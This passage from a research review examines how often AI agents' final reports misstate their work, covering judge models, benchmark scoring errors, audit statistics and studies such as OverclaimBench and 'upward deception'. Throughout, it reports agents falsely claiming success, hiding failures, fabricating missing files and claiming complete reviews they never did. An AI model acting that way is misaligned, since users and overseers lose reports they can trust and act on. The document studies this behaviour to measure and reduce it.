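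Part of the disagreement may come from different standards. The human coder asked whether an action in the log supported the claim, which is a demanding test for an outcome such as "the bug is fixed". In an earlier round that included a middle option, 77% of the judgements were "partial". The 67% isn't an estimate for all reports, because the sample was deliberately chosen to cover the judge's different verdict categories.

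Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich drew no conclusions from the judge's count of unsupported claims. They kept the omission measure because a lenient judge finds too many matches, which makes omission look lower than it is.

In principle, researchers can correct for a lenient judge. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula first developed for imperfect medical tests:

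$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

Here $\hat{p}$ is the share of claims the judge accepts, $q_1$ is the probability that it accepts a supported claim, $q_0$ is the probability that it rejects an unsupported one, and $\hat{\theta}$ is the corrected share of supported claims. The 99 hand-checked verdicts give $q_1 = 29/36 \approx 0.81$ and $q_0 = 26/63 \approx 0.41$.

With those values the denominator is only about 0.22, so the correction magnifies small differences in the judge's acceptance rate. The corrected figure would be 6% if the judge accepted 60% of a new batch of claims, and about 75% if it accepted 75%. For a judge that accepted 67% of an unlimited number of new claims, Lee and colleagues' method gives a 95% confidence interval from 0% to about 83%. Only more hand-checking or a better judge can narrow that range. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*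 (2026) warns that corrections become unstable when the hand-labelled set is small, and that diagnostics can reveal a poor judge but not fully make up for one.

Judges of screen agents have also often passed failed runs. Rosset and colleagues compared several judges' verdicts with human labels on two sets of web tasks. Two established judges, WebVoyager's and WebJudge, passed between 22% and 60% of the runs that people had marked as failures. The Universal Verifier passed 1% of such runs on one set and 8% on the other, but it rejected almost a third of the runs that people had marked as successes. With a newer model, GPT-5.2, the established judges passed fewer failed runs but rejected more successful ones.

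According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), judge models treat longer and more complex sequences of actions as evidence that an agent has completed its task, which may be one cause of their leniency. This would make them least reliable on long jobs, where a user depends most on the report.

Human judgment is an imperfect standard too. In Rosset and colleagues' study, human annotators agreed on whether a task had succeeded with a kappa of only 0.53 to 0.57. After seeing the Universal Verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts, nearly always from success to failure because they had missed something. Some may have deferred to the verifier, but the direction of the changes suggests that people who check long runs by eye also tend to be lenient.

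Researchers can avoid relying on human labels by planting known faults. Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, copied correct runs from a simulated customer-support desk and introduced one fault into each copy, such as a refund without the required eligibility check. Four types of fault left the agent's final reply unchanged. A judge that saw only the customer's request and that reply flagged between 34% and 76% of these faults, depending on the type, but it flagged the matching fault-free runs just as often. It could not detect the faults because the replies were identical.

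When Mohammadi gave the same model every step and told it to check each one, it caught all the faults of those four types and raised no false alarms in 100 correct runs. But it was still poor at checking the reply itself. It always caught one of four invented promises to customers, but flagged the other three only once in 42 cases. The judges were small models. Stronger ones may do better, which a test of this kind would show.

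A checker can also decline to give a verdict when it has too little evidence. On OSWorld tasks, Sun and colleagues' system reached a verdict in 78% of runs, and 88.7% of those verdicts matched the benchmark's official result. A simpler judge that always gave a verdict matched it in 73.4% of runs. Both match rates, though, only measure agreement with the benchmark's own scoring script.

### When the scoring script is wrong

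Studies of false success usually rely on a script to establish the end state. If the script wrongly rejects a finished task, the agent's truthful "Done" counts as a false success.

The 15.3% of failure verdicts that Dong, Ma and colleagues found to be wrong fall into two groups. In 16 runs (10.7%), the script had rejected a valid result. For example, an agent on the web benchmark WebArena correctly listed five book recommendations but was marked as failing. In another 7 runs (4.7%), the task was broken. One OSWorld task was to display the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery information. An agent that claimed success there would still have been wrong, so a true report of success could be mistaken for a false one only in the 16 runs with valid results.

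The effect on a measured false-success rate could be larger than 10.7%, because agents that finish a task usually say so. Suppose all 16 of those agents claimed success, and so did 60% of the 122 that had really failed. About 89 reports would then look like false successes, but 16 of them (18%) would be true.

The 15.3% figure is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from 10.4% to 22.0%. On a subset of 104 runs, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 7.7% to 20.2% depending on the annotator. The rate also varied by benchmark, from none of 24 runs on WorkArena, a test of office software, to 5 of 23 on WebArena.

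Errors in the other direction, where a failed run is labelled successful, would hide false successes. Rosset and colleagues rechecked 30 web runs that a benchmark's human annotators had labelled successful, and judged 8 to be failures. The sample is small and the two groups used different guidelines, but the result suggests that such errors aren't rare.

### What spot checks can prove

A company that uses agents, or a person with some sighted help, can also measure the error rate directly by checking a random sample of reports against the records. Suppose an auditor checks 60 reports and finds no mismatch. If a share $p$ of all reports had mismatches, the chance of finding none in $n$ random checks would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that the audit can't rule out with 95% confidence:

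$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

If an audit of 60 reports finds no mismatches, the upper limit on the mismatch rate is about 5%, which would still allow 50 misleading reports in every thousand. A single mismatch among the 60 raises the limit to nearly 8%. Lowering the limit to 1% takes about 300 checks with no mismatches. A user who has checked ten reports and found nothing wrong can rule out only rates above about 26%.

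By the same arithmetic, finding no wrong verdicts in the 24 WorkArena runs is compatible with a true error rate of up to about 12%. Mohammadi uses a slightly more cautious method and puts the upper limit on the false-alarm rate at 3.6%, based on zero false alarms in 100 correct runs. If the false-alarm rate were that high and 5% of real runs contained faults, almost half of the judge's alarms would be false.

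These limits hold only if the sample is random and the checks are independent. Sixty bookings on the same website mostly show how the agent handles that website. The auditor also has to recognise mismatches. If the auditor misses half of them, 60 clean checks rule out only rates above about 10%.

A random sample will also contain few of the reports that matter most. If one run in a hundred involves a payment, 60 random checks will probably include at most one. An auditor who cares about payments should sample payment runs separately, and would need to check about 60 of them to get the same 5% limit.

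## How much does it tell you when an agent says it has finished?

Most people who give an agent a task will never audit a sample of its reports, so when it says "Done" they have to decide whether to believe it. How much they should trust it depends on how often the agent also says "Done" after failing. Kumar and colleagues measured this on 361 of the OSWorld tasks, using an agent that ran on Alibaba's Qwen3.7-Plus model and scored above the human level on the benchmark.

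The agent completed 290 tasks and failed 71, counting anything short of full marks as a failure. In roughly 9,100 calls to the model, it never used the "fail" command to end a run. Of the 71 failed runs, 64 ended in "done", six ran out of steps, and a content filter stopped the other. The agent mentioned an obstacle in only three of its 64 false claims of success.

### What a success claim is worth

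Although 90% of the failures came with a success claim, most success claims were true: 267 of 331. To find out what a claim is worth, a listener has to compare how often the agent makes it after succeeding and after failing. Bayes' rule combines those two rates with the odds of success before the agent says anything:

$$\frac{P(\text{success}\mid\text{claim})}{P(\text{failure}\mid\text{claim})} = \frac{P(\text{success})}{P(\text{failure})} \times \frac{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{success})}{P(\text{claim}\mid\text{failure})} = \frac{290}{71} \times \frac{267/290}{64/71} \approx 4.08 \times 1.02 \approx 4.17$$

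The second factor is only 1.02, so the claim hardly changes the odds. The listener should put the chance of failure at 19.7% before hearing "Done" and 19.3% after. The agent's claims are usually right because the agent usually succeeds, and an agent that said "Done" after every task would be right almost as often.

An equally skilled agent that reported more of its failures would be much more useful to someone who can't see the screen. If it reported half of them, about 12% of its success claims would be wrong. If it reported nine in ten, under 3% would be wrong.

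The sample of 71 failures is small, so the true share that end in a claim to have finished could plausibly be anywhere from 81% to 95%. Even at 81%, a claim would lower the chance of failure only to about 18%. If the scoring scripts rejected valid work as often as in the audit by Dong, Ma and colleagues, about eight of the 71 failures were really successes. A claim would still lower the chance of failure by only about half a percentage point in that case.

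You may learn more when an agent doesn't say it has finished. Thirty runs ended without that claim, and 23 of them were successes, but 20 of those successes were probably correct refusals. A separate stage of the system, the feasibility gate, checked whether each task was possible before the agent touched anything. It refused 20 of the 27 impossible tasks and none of the possible ones. Excluding those 20 runs, ten ended without a claim, and seven of them failed.

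The gate may also partly explain why the agent never admitted failure. The agent had contradictory instructions. One passage told it to call "fail" as soon as it thought a task was impossible, but another reserved "fail" for unrecoverable errors, such as a lost connection, and told it not to second-guess the gate. Seven impossible tasks got past the gate, and the agent falsely claimed success on all of them. In four of the seven, it had correctly written in its reasoning that the task could not be done, then deferred to the gate. Most of the 64 false claims came from possible tasks, but the narrow definition of "fail" may have discouraged the agent from admitting failure there too. A system with clearer instructions might do better.

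In this experiment, the listener could have learned more from the length of the run than from the claim. Claims that the agent made within ten steps were right 88% of the time, while claims after more than fifty steps were right 41% of the time. Kumar and colleagues use length as one input to an automatic alarm, but someone waiting for a notification can also notice that a five-minute job has taken an hour. The type of task matters too. The agent failed 28 of the 93 tasks that involved several applications, but only one of 23 in a code editor. It claimed success in 27 of those 28 failures, so the listener could not have used the claim to tell them from successes.

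### Are better agents less candid?

Kumar and colleagues also gave the 361 tasks to UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a much smaller model that anyone can download. It solved far fewer of them, but its success claims carried more information:

| | Qwen3.7-Plus agent | UI-TARS-1.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved | 290 of 361 | 113 of 361 |
| Success claims after a success | 267 of 290 (92%) | 96 of 113 (85%) |
| Success claims after a failure | 64 of 71 (90%) | 118 of 248 (48%) |
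| Chance of success before a claim | 80.3% | 31.3% |
| Chance of success after a claim | 80.7% | 44.9% |
| Admitted failures | 0 | 142 |

A person would still rather have the first agent book a hotel, because UI-TARS failed so often that more than half of its success claims were false. But a success claim raised the estimated chance that a run had succeeded by almost 14 percentage points, and the absence of one was a strong warning, since 130 of the 147 runs without a claim had failed.

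Two agents are too few to support Kumar and colleagues' conclusion that greater capability improved the agent's work and removed its willingness to report trouble. The agents also differ in size, maker, instructions and surrounding software, and only the stronger one had a gate that removed most impossible tasks, where admitting failure is the right answer.

The 142 admissions may also be weak evidence that the model was willing to report bad news. UI-TARS hit the 100-step limit in 147 runs, so many of its "admissions" may only record that the software cut it off. At least 12 of the admissions came from runs that the benchmark scored as successes. An automatic "ran out of steps" message is still useful to the person waiting.

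A stronger agent could also admit fewer of its failures without being less honest. Suppose two agents admit every failure they notice and can't fix. The stronger one fixes most of the problems it notices, so its remaining failures mostly come from problems it missed. It would then sincerely report success on nearly all the tasks it fails.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* covers 9,876 runs by eight models on tau2-bench, a simulated customer-service desk where agents change flights, process returns and fix phone problems. A program checks the database after each run, and 1,730 runs failed. The paper sorts the closing messages of the failed runs by their wording. Phrases such as "successfully" or "all set" count as a success claim, and phrases such as "I'm unable to" count as an admission. By this method, 36% of the failures ended in a false success claim, 44% ended in an admission,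 and the rest were ambiguous. The method agreed with human readers in 91.5% of 200 sampled cases.

The share of failures that were false successes varied widely by model, from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking. It was 30–35% for the two Claude models and 40–50% for the Gemini models and GLM-5. GPT-5.2 was among the strongest models of its time, so a more capable model doesn't necessarily report false success more often when it fails. The Qwen models had the highest rates, so the 90% in the OSWorld experiment may partly reflect that model family.

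Candour can also depend on the task. One developer, working alone, ran a browser agent 160 times on four small web tasks, with 20 runs for each combination of task and model. A program checked the final state of the page against a condition that the agent never saw. The table gives the number of runs in which the agent failed and reported success:

| Task | Mistral Small | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
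| Log in to a website | 0 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Add elements until there is a set number | 18 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Operate controls that appear and disappear | 20 of 20 | 19 of 20 |
| Delete elements until one is left | 12 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

No agent admitted failure in any of the 160 runs. Of the 96 failed runs, 91 ended with the agent claiming success, and the other five, all Mistral Small deletion runs, reached the step limit without a conclusion. If every successful run also ended in a success claim, the failure rate was 59% among runs with a claim and 60% overall, a difference almost as small as in the OSWorld experiment.

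Neither model was consistently more reliable. Mistral Small did slightly better on the counting task and much worse on the deletion task, so a user could not have picked the safer model without knowing the task.

This is weaker evidence than the benchmark studies. Nobody else has repeated the experiment, both models are small, and 20 runs are enough to distinguish a rate of 0% from 100% but not 60% from 70%. The developer also tested a third model on the login task. It sometimes logged itself out and then reported success, and it failed in 10% to 60% of runs depending on the session. Failure rates near 100% on two of the tasks might also mean that the models misunderstood the instructions. If so, they may have had no reason to doubt their reports.

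### When agents do admit failure

In a separate condition, the developer ended the session halfway through the task by clearing the browser's cookies and reloading the page. This time, Mistral Small detected that the login page had returned and reported the problem honestly in 18 of 20 runs, so it could report a failure when the evidence was prominent on the screen.

On tau2-bench, false success varied most clearly by type of customer service. It made up 45% of failures in airline tasks, 47% in retail and 3% in telecom. Only the agent can change the records in the airline and retail tasks, while in the telecom tasks the simulated customer can also operate and check their own phone.

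Given these shares, a success claim is much stronger evidence of success in telecom than in airline. If we generously assume that every successful run ended in a success claim, hearing one would cut the chance of failure from 22% to 11% in airline and from 11% to 0.4% in telecom. The difference may be due to the telecom customer's ability to check the result, which would be good news for anyone who can inspect at least part of it. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* treats this explanation as a hypothesis, because telecom was the only domain of its kind and differed from the others in many ways.

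The same paper covers AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated email, payment, music and shopping apps. There the agent writes "success" or "fail" into a database, so nobody has to interpret its wording. Of 1,879 failed runs with a recorded verdict, 1,425 (76%) were marked "success". The share was higher on the easiest tasks (88%) than on the hardest (70%). The models were old, such as GPT-4o. Two other agent designs always wrote "success" when they stopped, whatever had happened, so the paper leaves them out.

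Clear evidence of failure does not always lead to an admission. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, gave 11 models 200 tasks that could not be completed as requested, because a tool was broken or a file was missing or useless. They call the resulting behaviour "upward deception", after employees who hide bad news from their bosses. Let $\Phi$ be a function that returns 1 if the evidence in front of it indicates success at goal $g$, and 0 otherwise. An agent deceives upward when its final report $R_f$ looks like success and the record of the run $\tau$ does not:

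$$\Phi(R_f, g) > \Phi(\tau, g)$$

The definition requires no intent to deceive, so it also covers an agent that has misunderstood its own results. The researchers used five set-ups:

| Obstacle | Misleading response | Average of 11 models | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading files is broken | Answers without mentioning it | 62.5% | 27.5–97.5% |
| The file lacks the needed information | Answers without mentioning it | 76.4% | 55–90% |
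| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is next to it | Silently uses the other file | 53.6% | 2.5–90% |
| There is no download tool | Doesn't report the failed download | 72.1% | 30–97.5% |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Doesn't report the failed download | 60.7% | 0–82.5% |

In the last set-up, the agents made up the missing file in an average of 45% of runs and saved it without any sign that it was synthetic. A user who checked the folder would find a document with the right name and plausible contents. Someone using a screen reader might not notice the problem even after reading the whole document.

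Unlike the web agent whose session had ended, these agents could still produce something that looked like an answer. That may be why they so often carried on despite error messages. Many requests also required an answer in a fixed format, such as one of several options. When Guo and colleagues dropped that requirement, the rate of misleading answers fell from 87.5% to 47.5% for one DeepSeek model, from 95% to 72.5% for Kimi K2, and from 87.5% to 52.5% for GLM-4.5. A phone user who asks for "just a yes or no" may make an honest answer less likely.

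Telling the same three models not to guess and to report any problem also helped. Their rates fell from 64% to 25%, from 83% to 50%, and from 78% to 30%. A user can easily add this instruction to a spoken request, but that alone would not make the answer trustworthy.

These models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-5 was both one of the agents and the judge of all the answers. An agent's behavior in one test can also be a poor guide to its behavior in another. GPT-5 never concealed a failed download when the file didn't exist, but it did so in 72.5% of runs when the download tool was missing.

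Pressure makes agents less candid. *DecepEval* (2026), a test of deception by agents, compares neutral instructions with ones that push for a good result, for example by warning that an honest report of unfinished code will lower the agent's score. Deception was more common under pressure in all three types of task. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a published report on the model's abilities and safety tests, describes it as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models. It more often follows a developer's instructions to assert something false. The person listening to an agent may never have seen those instructions, because the company that offers the service usually writes them.

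### Current models

Newer models fail less often, but they still tend to report their failures as successes. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which the agents operated from screenshots alone. In December, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 each scored 98%. Across all the models tested, 400 finished attempts lost points, and in 349 of them (87%) the agent reported the work as done without naming any limitation.

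Many of these attempts were probably close to perfect, since the grader gives partial credit and can deduct a point for a single wrong cell. The instructions also told the agents to finish once they believed the work was complete, so an agent that had misread a number would naturally report success. Misreading accounted for 48% to 100% of the lost points in each of the seven models that Artificial Analysis examined closely. A user who can't see the spreadsheet can't detect a misread figure from the agent's report, because the report is consistent with the mistake, as it was when Operator described a blue slide background as purple.

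Asking for a second attempt might not help much either. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items the model got wrong every time.

The laboratories now measure false reports themselves. According to Smyth and colleagues, Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for "false completion claims" in their system cards, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours that OpenAI found in coding traffic. The two labels cover similar behaviour, but the results are comparable only if the laboratories count the same kind of run. An agent that seldom fails can have a very low rate of false reports across all runs, even if it reports every failure as a success.

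Anthropic has published at least one large improvement. Digital Applied (2026), a company that reviewed Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for software teams, cites a 4.6% rate of dishonest code summaries for Fable 5, compared with 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. But when Smyth and colleagues asked Fable 5 to review folders of files, it skipped some files in 53 of 100 runs and claimed a complete review in 39 of those 53. The tests differ, so both results can be right. A model that summarises its code honestly may still overstate how much it read.

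Neither figure comes from a computer-use agent working on a screen. A lead agent may also tell the user that a task is done because a subagent said so, without checking the work. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgement that Claude Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents "without verifying them".

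## What do reports leave out or overstate about the work?

A report usually says that the task is done and describes some of the work, and that description can also mislead. The large studies of these descriptions cover coding agents, because many developers publish their coding agents' logs along with what the agents wrote. Few public records of screen agents include the agent's final message.

The kinds of error found in coding agents' reports probably carry over to screen work better than the error rates do. A coding agent that takes a successful build as proof that a feature works makes the same mistake as a booking agent that takes a loading page for a confirmation. But coding agents can run tests, and their users can run the program and complain if it doesn't work. Someone who can't see the screen has fewer ways to discover an error, so a study that relied on complaints would find fewer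 errors in screen work even if the reports were just as bad.

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected real coding sessions from developers who had installed Entire.io, a tool that records every prompt, reply and tool call and links them to the resulting code. The first release, in April 2026, had fewer than 6,000 sessions from 205 public code projects. By September the collection had grown to almost 18,000 sessions from 707 projects.

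These developers are early adopters who chose to publish their sessions. About 69% of the sessions come from Anthropic's Claude Code, and about 16% come from Entire.io's own project. If a developer throws away everything an agent did, the session never reaches the collection, so some of the worst failures are probably missing. The developers also supervise closely: in the Claude Code sessions, they corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure in about 46% of their prompts.

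### How much of the work a report covers

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich applied their measures to the first release and found that, across 5,115 sessions, the closing message referred to an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. A language model given only the message scored an average of 0.20 out of 1 at reconstructing the types of action, which they describe as recovering about a fifth of the log.

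Reports refer to little of the log and score low for recoverability mainly because they are short. A report of typical length can refer to at most 7% of the log, and the median report referred to about 5%. A completely accurate list of four actions from a 59-action session would score only 0.13 for recoverability, and the median score was 0.14.

A brief report gives a person on the phone little warning that the work went badly. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code.

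Agents often departed from their plans, abandoning an average of 28% of the planned steps. Their reports did not generally resemble the plan more than the log, and the median repair score, which measures this, was exactly zero. But the score tended to rise as agents departed further from their plans (correlation 0.55). For example, an agent that planned to filter hotels by price and never did so might still report the filtering.

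Part of that correlation follows from the formulas, however. If an agent carries out its whole plan in order, the log contains the plan, so anything in the report that matches the plan also matches the log. Repair then can't be above zero, whatever the agent writes. More generally, the report's match with the plan can exceed its match with the log by no more than the number of planned steps missing from the log:

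$$\mathrm{Rep} \le \frac{|P|}{|R|} \times \mathrm{Div}(P,L)$$

The highest possible repair score therefore rises with divergence. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich controlled for the lengths of the plan, log and report, and the effect barely changed, but controlling for length does not remove the built-in link. Scoring each plan and log against a report from a different session would show how much of the rise comes from how the score is calculated. Until someone does that, the drift towards the plan is plausible but not well established.

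### When an omission is a fault

An omission is a fault when the missing fact would have changed what the person did next, so a high omission score alone is no reason to blame the agent. Most travellers, for example, would have acted differently if they had known about the unrequested insurance.

An omission can also make the rest of the report misleading. In one session, an agent reported "All tests pass" after searching the test files without running any. In another, the agent said it had pushed its changes to the shared copy of the project, but the log contained no push. If the agents had added "I didn't run the tests" or "I haven't pushed the changes yet", the developers would have known what was left to do.

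Reports often omit that the agent didn't check the results they describe. About a third of the 20,641 claims that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich extracted were about outcomes, such as a fixed bug. A listener needs to know how the agent established an outcome, but a short report may well omit this.

### How often reports contain unfaithful claims

Yang and colleagues estimated how common unsupported claims are by randomly selecting 500 SWE-chat sessions and taking one report from each where they could. One author compared the claims in 435 work reports with the records that preceded them, and another checked the results. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports, or 37.24%. The range is about 33% to 42%, accounting only for sampling error.

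One false detail makes a report unfaithful even if the agent did the job well, so the 37% is not the share of tasks that failed. The true share of unfaithful reports could be higher, because Yang and colleagues did not count claims that the records couldn't settle.

Unfaithful claims cluster in the same reports, so a person who catches one has good reason to doubt the rest of that report. Of the 162 reports with at least one unfaithful claim, 100 had more than one. Yang and colleagues' published scores for their automatic checker imply that roughly a fifth of the 2,356 claims in its test were unfaithful. If those had been spread evenly, probably more than half of the reports would have contained one, but fewer did.

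To see what kinds of false claims agents make, Yang and colleagues used their separate set of claims that users had challenged. The records showed whether 339 of these were true or false. The table gives a coding case for each category and an invented equivalent from the hotel example. The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to two categories.

| Category | Share | What happened in a coding session | What it might look like in a booking |
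|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | The agent said "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong copy of the project | The agent saves the room to a wish list and reports it as booked |
| Misreported observation | 13.3% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do items when there were ten | The agent reads 140 euros as 104 |
| Faulty technical explanation | 12.4% | The agent blamed one audio component for silence without isolating the cause | The agent blames the card when the payment page timed out |
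| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | The agent called a new release healthy, but the health check was for an older version | The agent cites the confirmation of an earlier booking |

Many of these agents had done real work. The one that sent its changes to the wrong place had also merged the code and passed 225 tests. Another correctly raised a service's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000, then told the user to search again to see everything. It never checked that the web page used the new default. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so the change had no effect there.

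In 56 of the 339 claims, the agent treated an intermediate result as proof that something worked. One agent tested a plug-in with a stand-in for the program it belonged to, and the test passed in 19 milliseconds. The agent told the user that the real program should start normally, but the program froze on the next attempt. A computer-use agent can make the same mistake when a page shows "Submitted" before the website has processed the request.

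The 69.3% share of overstated success may be too high for unfaithful claims in general, because the set depends on users to challenge the claims. Users are likely to notice when a program still crashes after the agent has "fixed" it, but they may never notice a wrong count or a mistaken explanation.

Sorting out a challenged claim took an average of 4.3 further user turns and 12.7 minutes of recorded agent time. The median was three turns and 5.6 minutes, but one case in ten took more than 32 minutes. These times include repairs and unfinished work after some challenges, so correcting the report alone would often have been quicker. They exclude the time users spent reading and deciding what to say. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40% of their messages in these cases, compared with 18% in a random sample from other sessions.

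All of these consequences arose only after a user noticed a problem. In one case, the user restarted a server and saw the database errors that the agent said it had prevented. A traveller who can't see the booking site might have no such warning before reaching the hotel.

### What users object to

*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines users' objections in 20,574 coding sessions, 5,785 from SWE-chat and the rest from SpecStory, another tool that saves developers' conversations with agents. Yang and colleagues took their challenged claims from the same set of objections, so the two studies are not independent.

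Tang and colleagues used GPT-5.4 to find every episode in which a developer corrected an agent or objected to what it had done. In 22.58% of the 16,118 episodes, the agent had misreported its own work. Only ignoring an explicit instruction (38.33%) and misunderstanding the request (26.95%) were more common.

In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction, typically by reporting that it had met a condition when it had not. For example, a booking agent told to find a room under 150 euros could book a more expensive one and report that it met the budget. A person who heard only that report would have no reason to object.

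Between February 2025 and April 2026, objections became less frequent per user turn, but a larger share of them concerned misreporting. Other problems may just have declined faster. Command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger jobs, also became a larger part of the data, and misreporting was more common in them than in code editors (26.66% against 20.36% of episodes). The increase was not statistically significant within either type of session. The trend is therefore weak evidence that agents are becoming less honest about their work.

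Agents rarely corrected themselves unprompted. Tang and colleagues could see a resolution in only 1,504 of the episodes. The agent fixed the problem on its own in about 45 of those (3%), and only after the developer objected in 91.49%. The data can't show how often agents silently corrected an error before anyone complained, but they suggest that waiting for an agent to retract a false report is a poor strategy.

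Developers also seem to leave many false reports unchallenged. The 22.58% share amounts to about 3,640 episodes, so at most 18% of the sessions contained a misreport that a developer challenged. Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim in 37% of the reports they checked, with only one report per session. The samples differ, and their annotators counted small errors that a busy developer might reasonably ignore, but developers probably missed some serious ones too.

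The figure is much lower when only severe overselling of success is counted. Baumann and colleagues cite an analysis by the research group Transluce that found it in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. Most unfaithful reports may therefore contain only limited errors, though a limited error can still put someone on the wrong flight.

### Claims to have read everything

Some false claims can be checked without a complaint or much human judgement. OverclaimBench, a file-review test by Smyth and colleagues, compares what an agent says it read with what it opened. Its five scenarios include a security audit of a billing service with 100 files, a review of 240 mathematical proofs, and a work plan that draws on 519 documents. The material in each scenario fits within the model's context window, so the agent could have read everything.

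Smyth and colleagues ran 12 models 20 times on each scenario, except for the three involving code, which Gemini 3.1 Pro refused. The agents had to deliver a short brief and explain how they had scoped their review. One line of a file was enough for it to count as read, even if that line came from a list of search results or reached only a subagent.

A brief on an incomplete review could disclose the gap, omit it, or falsely describe the review as complete. Smyth and colleagues call the brief misleading in the last two cases.

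Agents left at least one file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Of those 774 briefs, 409 falsely claimed a complete review, 213 did not mention the gap and 152 admitted it. The misleading share was therefore 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, or 55% of all runs. Results for six of the models show how differently they misled:

| Model | Incomplete reviews, out of 100 | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete reviews |
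|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 25 | 0 | 36 | 59.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 60 | 21 | 8 | 31 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 13 | 1 | 39 | 75.5% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 20 | 54 | 8 | 75.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 3 | 22 | 34 | 94.9% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 3 | 31 | 44 | 96.2% |

Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-luna are the extremes among all 12 models. Fable 5 and Grok-4.6 have almost the same share of misleading reports, but Fable 5 usually made a false claim, while Grok-4.6 usually didn't mention the gap in its work. An agent that only left out the gap might answer honestly if the user asked, "Did you read every file?" The test didn't include such follow-up questions, so it can't show how often that would work.

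Smyth and colleagues found that the false claims were about equally common among agents that had read less than a tenth of the text and agents that had read almost all of it.

Delegating work to subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews but didn't improve disclosure of what was incomplete. Smyth and colleagues either required or prohibited subagents in 1,200 further runs with six Claude and GPT models. Reviews were incomplete in 342 of 600 runs when subagents were prohibited and 195 of 600 when they were required. The share of incomplete reviews that were misleading rose from 80.7% to 93.8% when subagents were required, though the increase was clear only for the Claude models.

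A user would still be better off with the subagents. The share of all runs with a misleading brief fell from 46% to about 31% because fewer reviews were incomplete. But when the agents with subagents missed something, they almost never told the user. The remaining incomplete reviews may also have been unusual, with only a few unread files that the lead agent didn't know about.

The unread files sometimes contained important problems. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects that Smyth and colleagues had planted, while agents that had opened every file missed 32.4%. The difference comes mainly from how much the agents read, since they reported 83.2% of the defects when they had seen all the relevant lines and only 1.8% when they had not.

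Agents that admitted a gap missed even more defects (76.8%), but the user at least knew that someone needed to look again. A user who is falsely told that the review is complete doesn't have that reason to check.

The agents that opened every file still missed almost a third of the defects, so even a true claim to have opened them all is limited reassurance. In a smaller test with a single flawed proof, agents that approved it restated the faulty step in its correct form. They also said they had checked the argument line by line, although the faulty step was the only one without a justification. A supervisor can use a log to find files that an agent never opened, but not to confirm that it examined the others carefully.

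### Is selective reading a fault?

A good human auditor often doesn't read every file. Searching for risky patterns and then reading the suspicious parts can be a sensible use of time, so an agent that works this way hasn't necessarily done a bad job.

Smyth and colleagues would have counted a search that returned one line from every file as a full review, and 17.8% of the runs that passed had read less than half of the text. They also didn't mark an agent as misleading for leaving files unopened, as long as it said it had done so.

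The objection applies more strongly to the 213 briefs that didn't mention the gap. Some users would assume that a reviewer had been selective. But the agents were asked in their instructions how they had scoped the review, so an agent that left out the gap failed to answer a direct question.

Without those 213 briefs, 52.8% of the incomplete reviews would still be misleading, because they contained an explicit claim to have read files that the agent had never opened. But Grok-4.6's rate would drop from 75.6% to 9.8%, while Fable 5's would barely change, from 75.5% to 73.6%. Someone choosing an agent should therefore decide whether silence about a gap matters to them before relying on a ranking.

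The overall rates aren't forecasts for everyday jobs. Smyth and colleagues designed the folders to make a thorough review demanding, partly because simpler ones didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing Claude Opus, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer models.

A similar test for screen agents would need a different standard for what counts as reading. One page of search results can show a line about each of thirty hotels, so an agent that had only loaded the page would count as having read about all thirty. Loading that page might support the claim "I looked at thirty hotels", but not "I compared their cancellation terms" if those terms appear only on the hotels' own pages.

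## Why does an agent's report differ from what it did?

An agent might load one page of search results and then claim to have compared the cancellation terms of thirty hotels. The false claim alone doesn't show what went wrong. The agent may have misread a screen, relied on a page that had since changed, taken an action that didn't match its reasoning, or reported something it had only attempted as done. Each of these can happen without any intent to mislead, and several can occur in one run. The evidence is uneven because most studies that isolate one of these causes cover what the agent saw or did but not its closing message.

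### Misreading what changed on the screen

After each action, the agent receives a new screenshot and has to work out what the action did. In *Desktop-Delta Bench*, Pillai, Nayak and Chen (2026) tested this ability separately. They recorded people doing office work on an Ubuntu desktop and showed eight models screenshots from the recordings.

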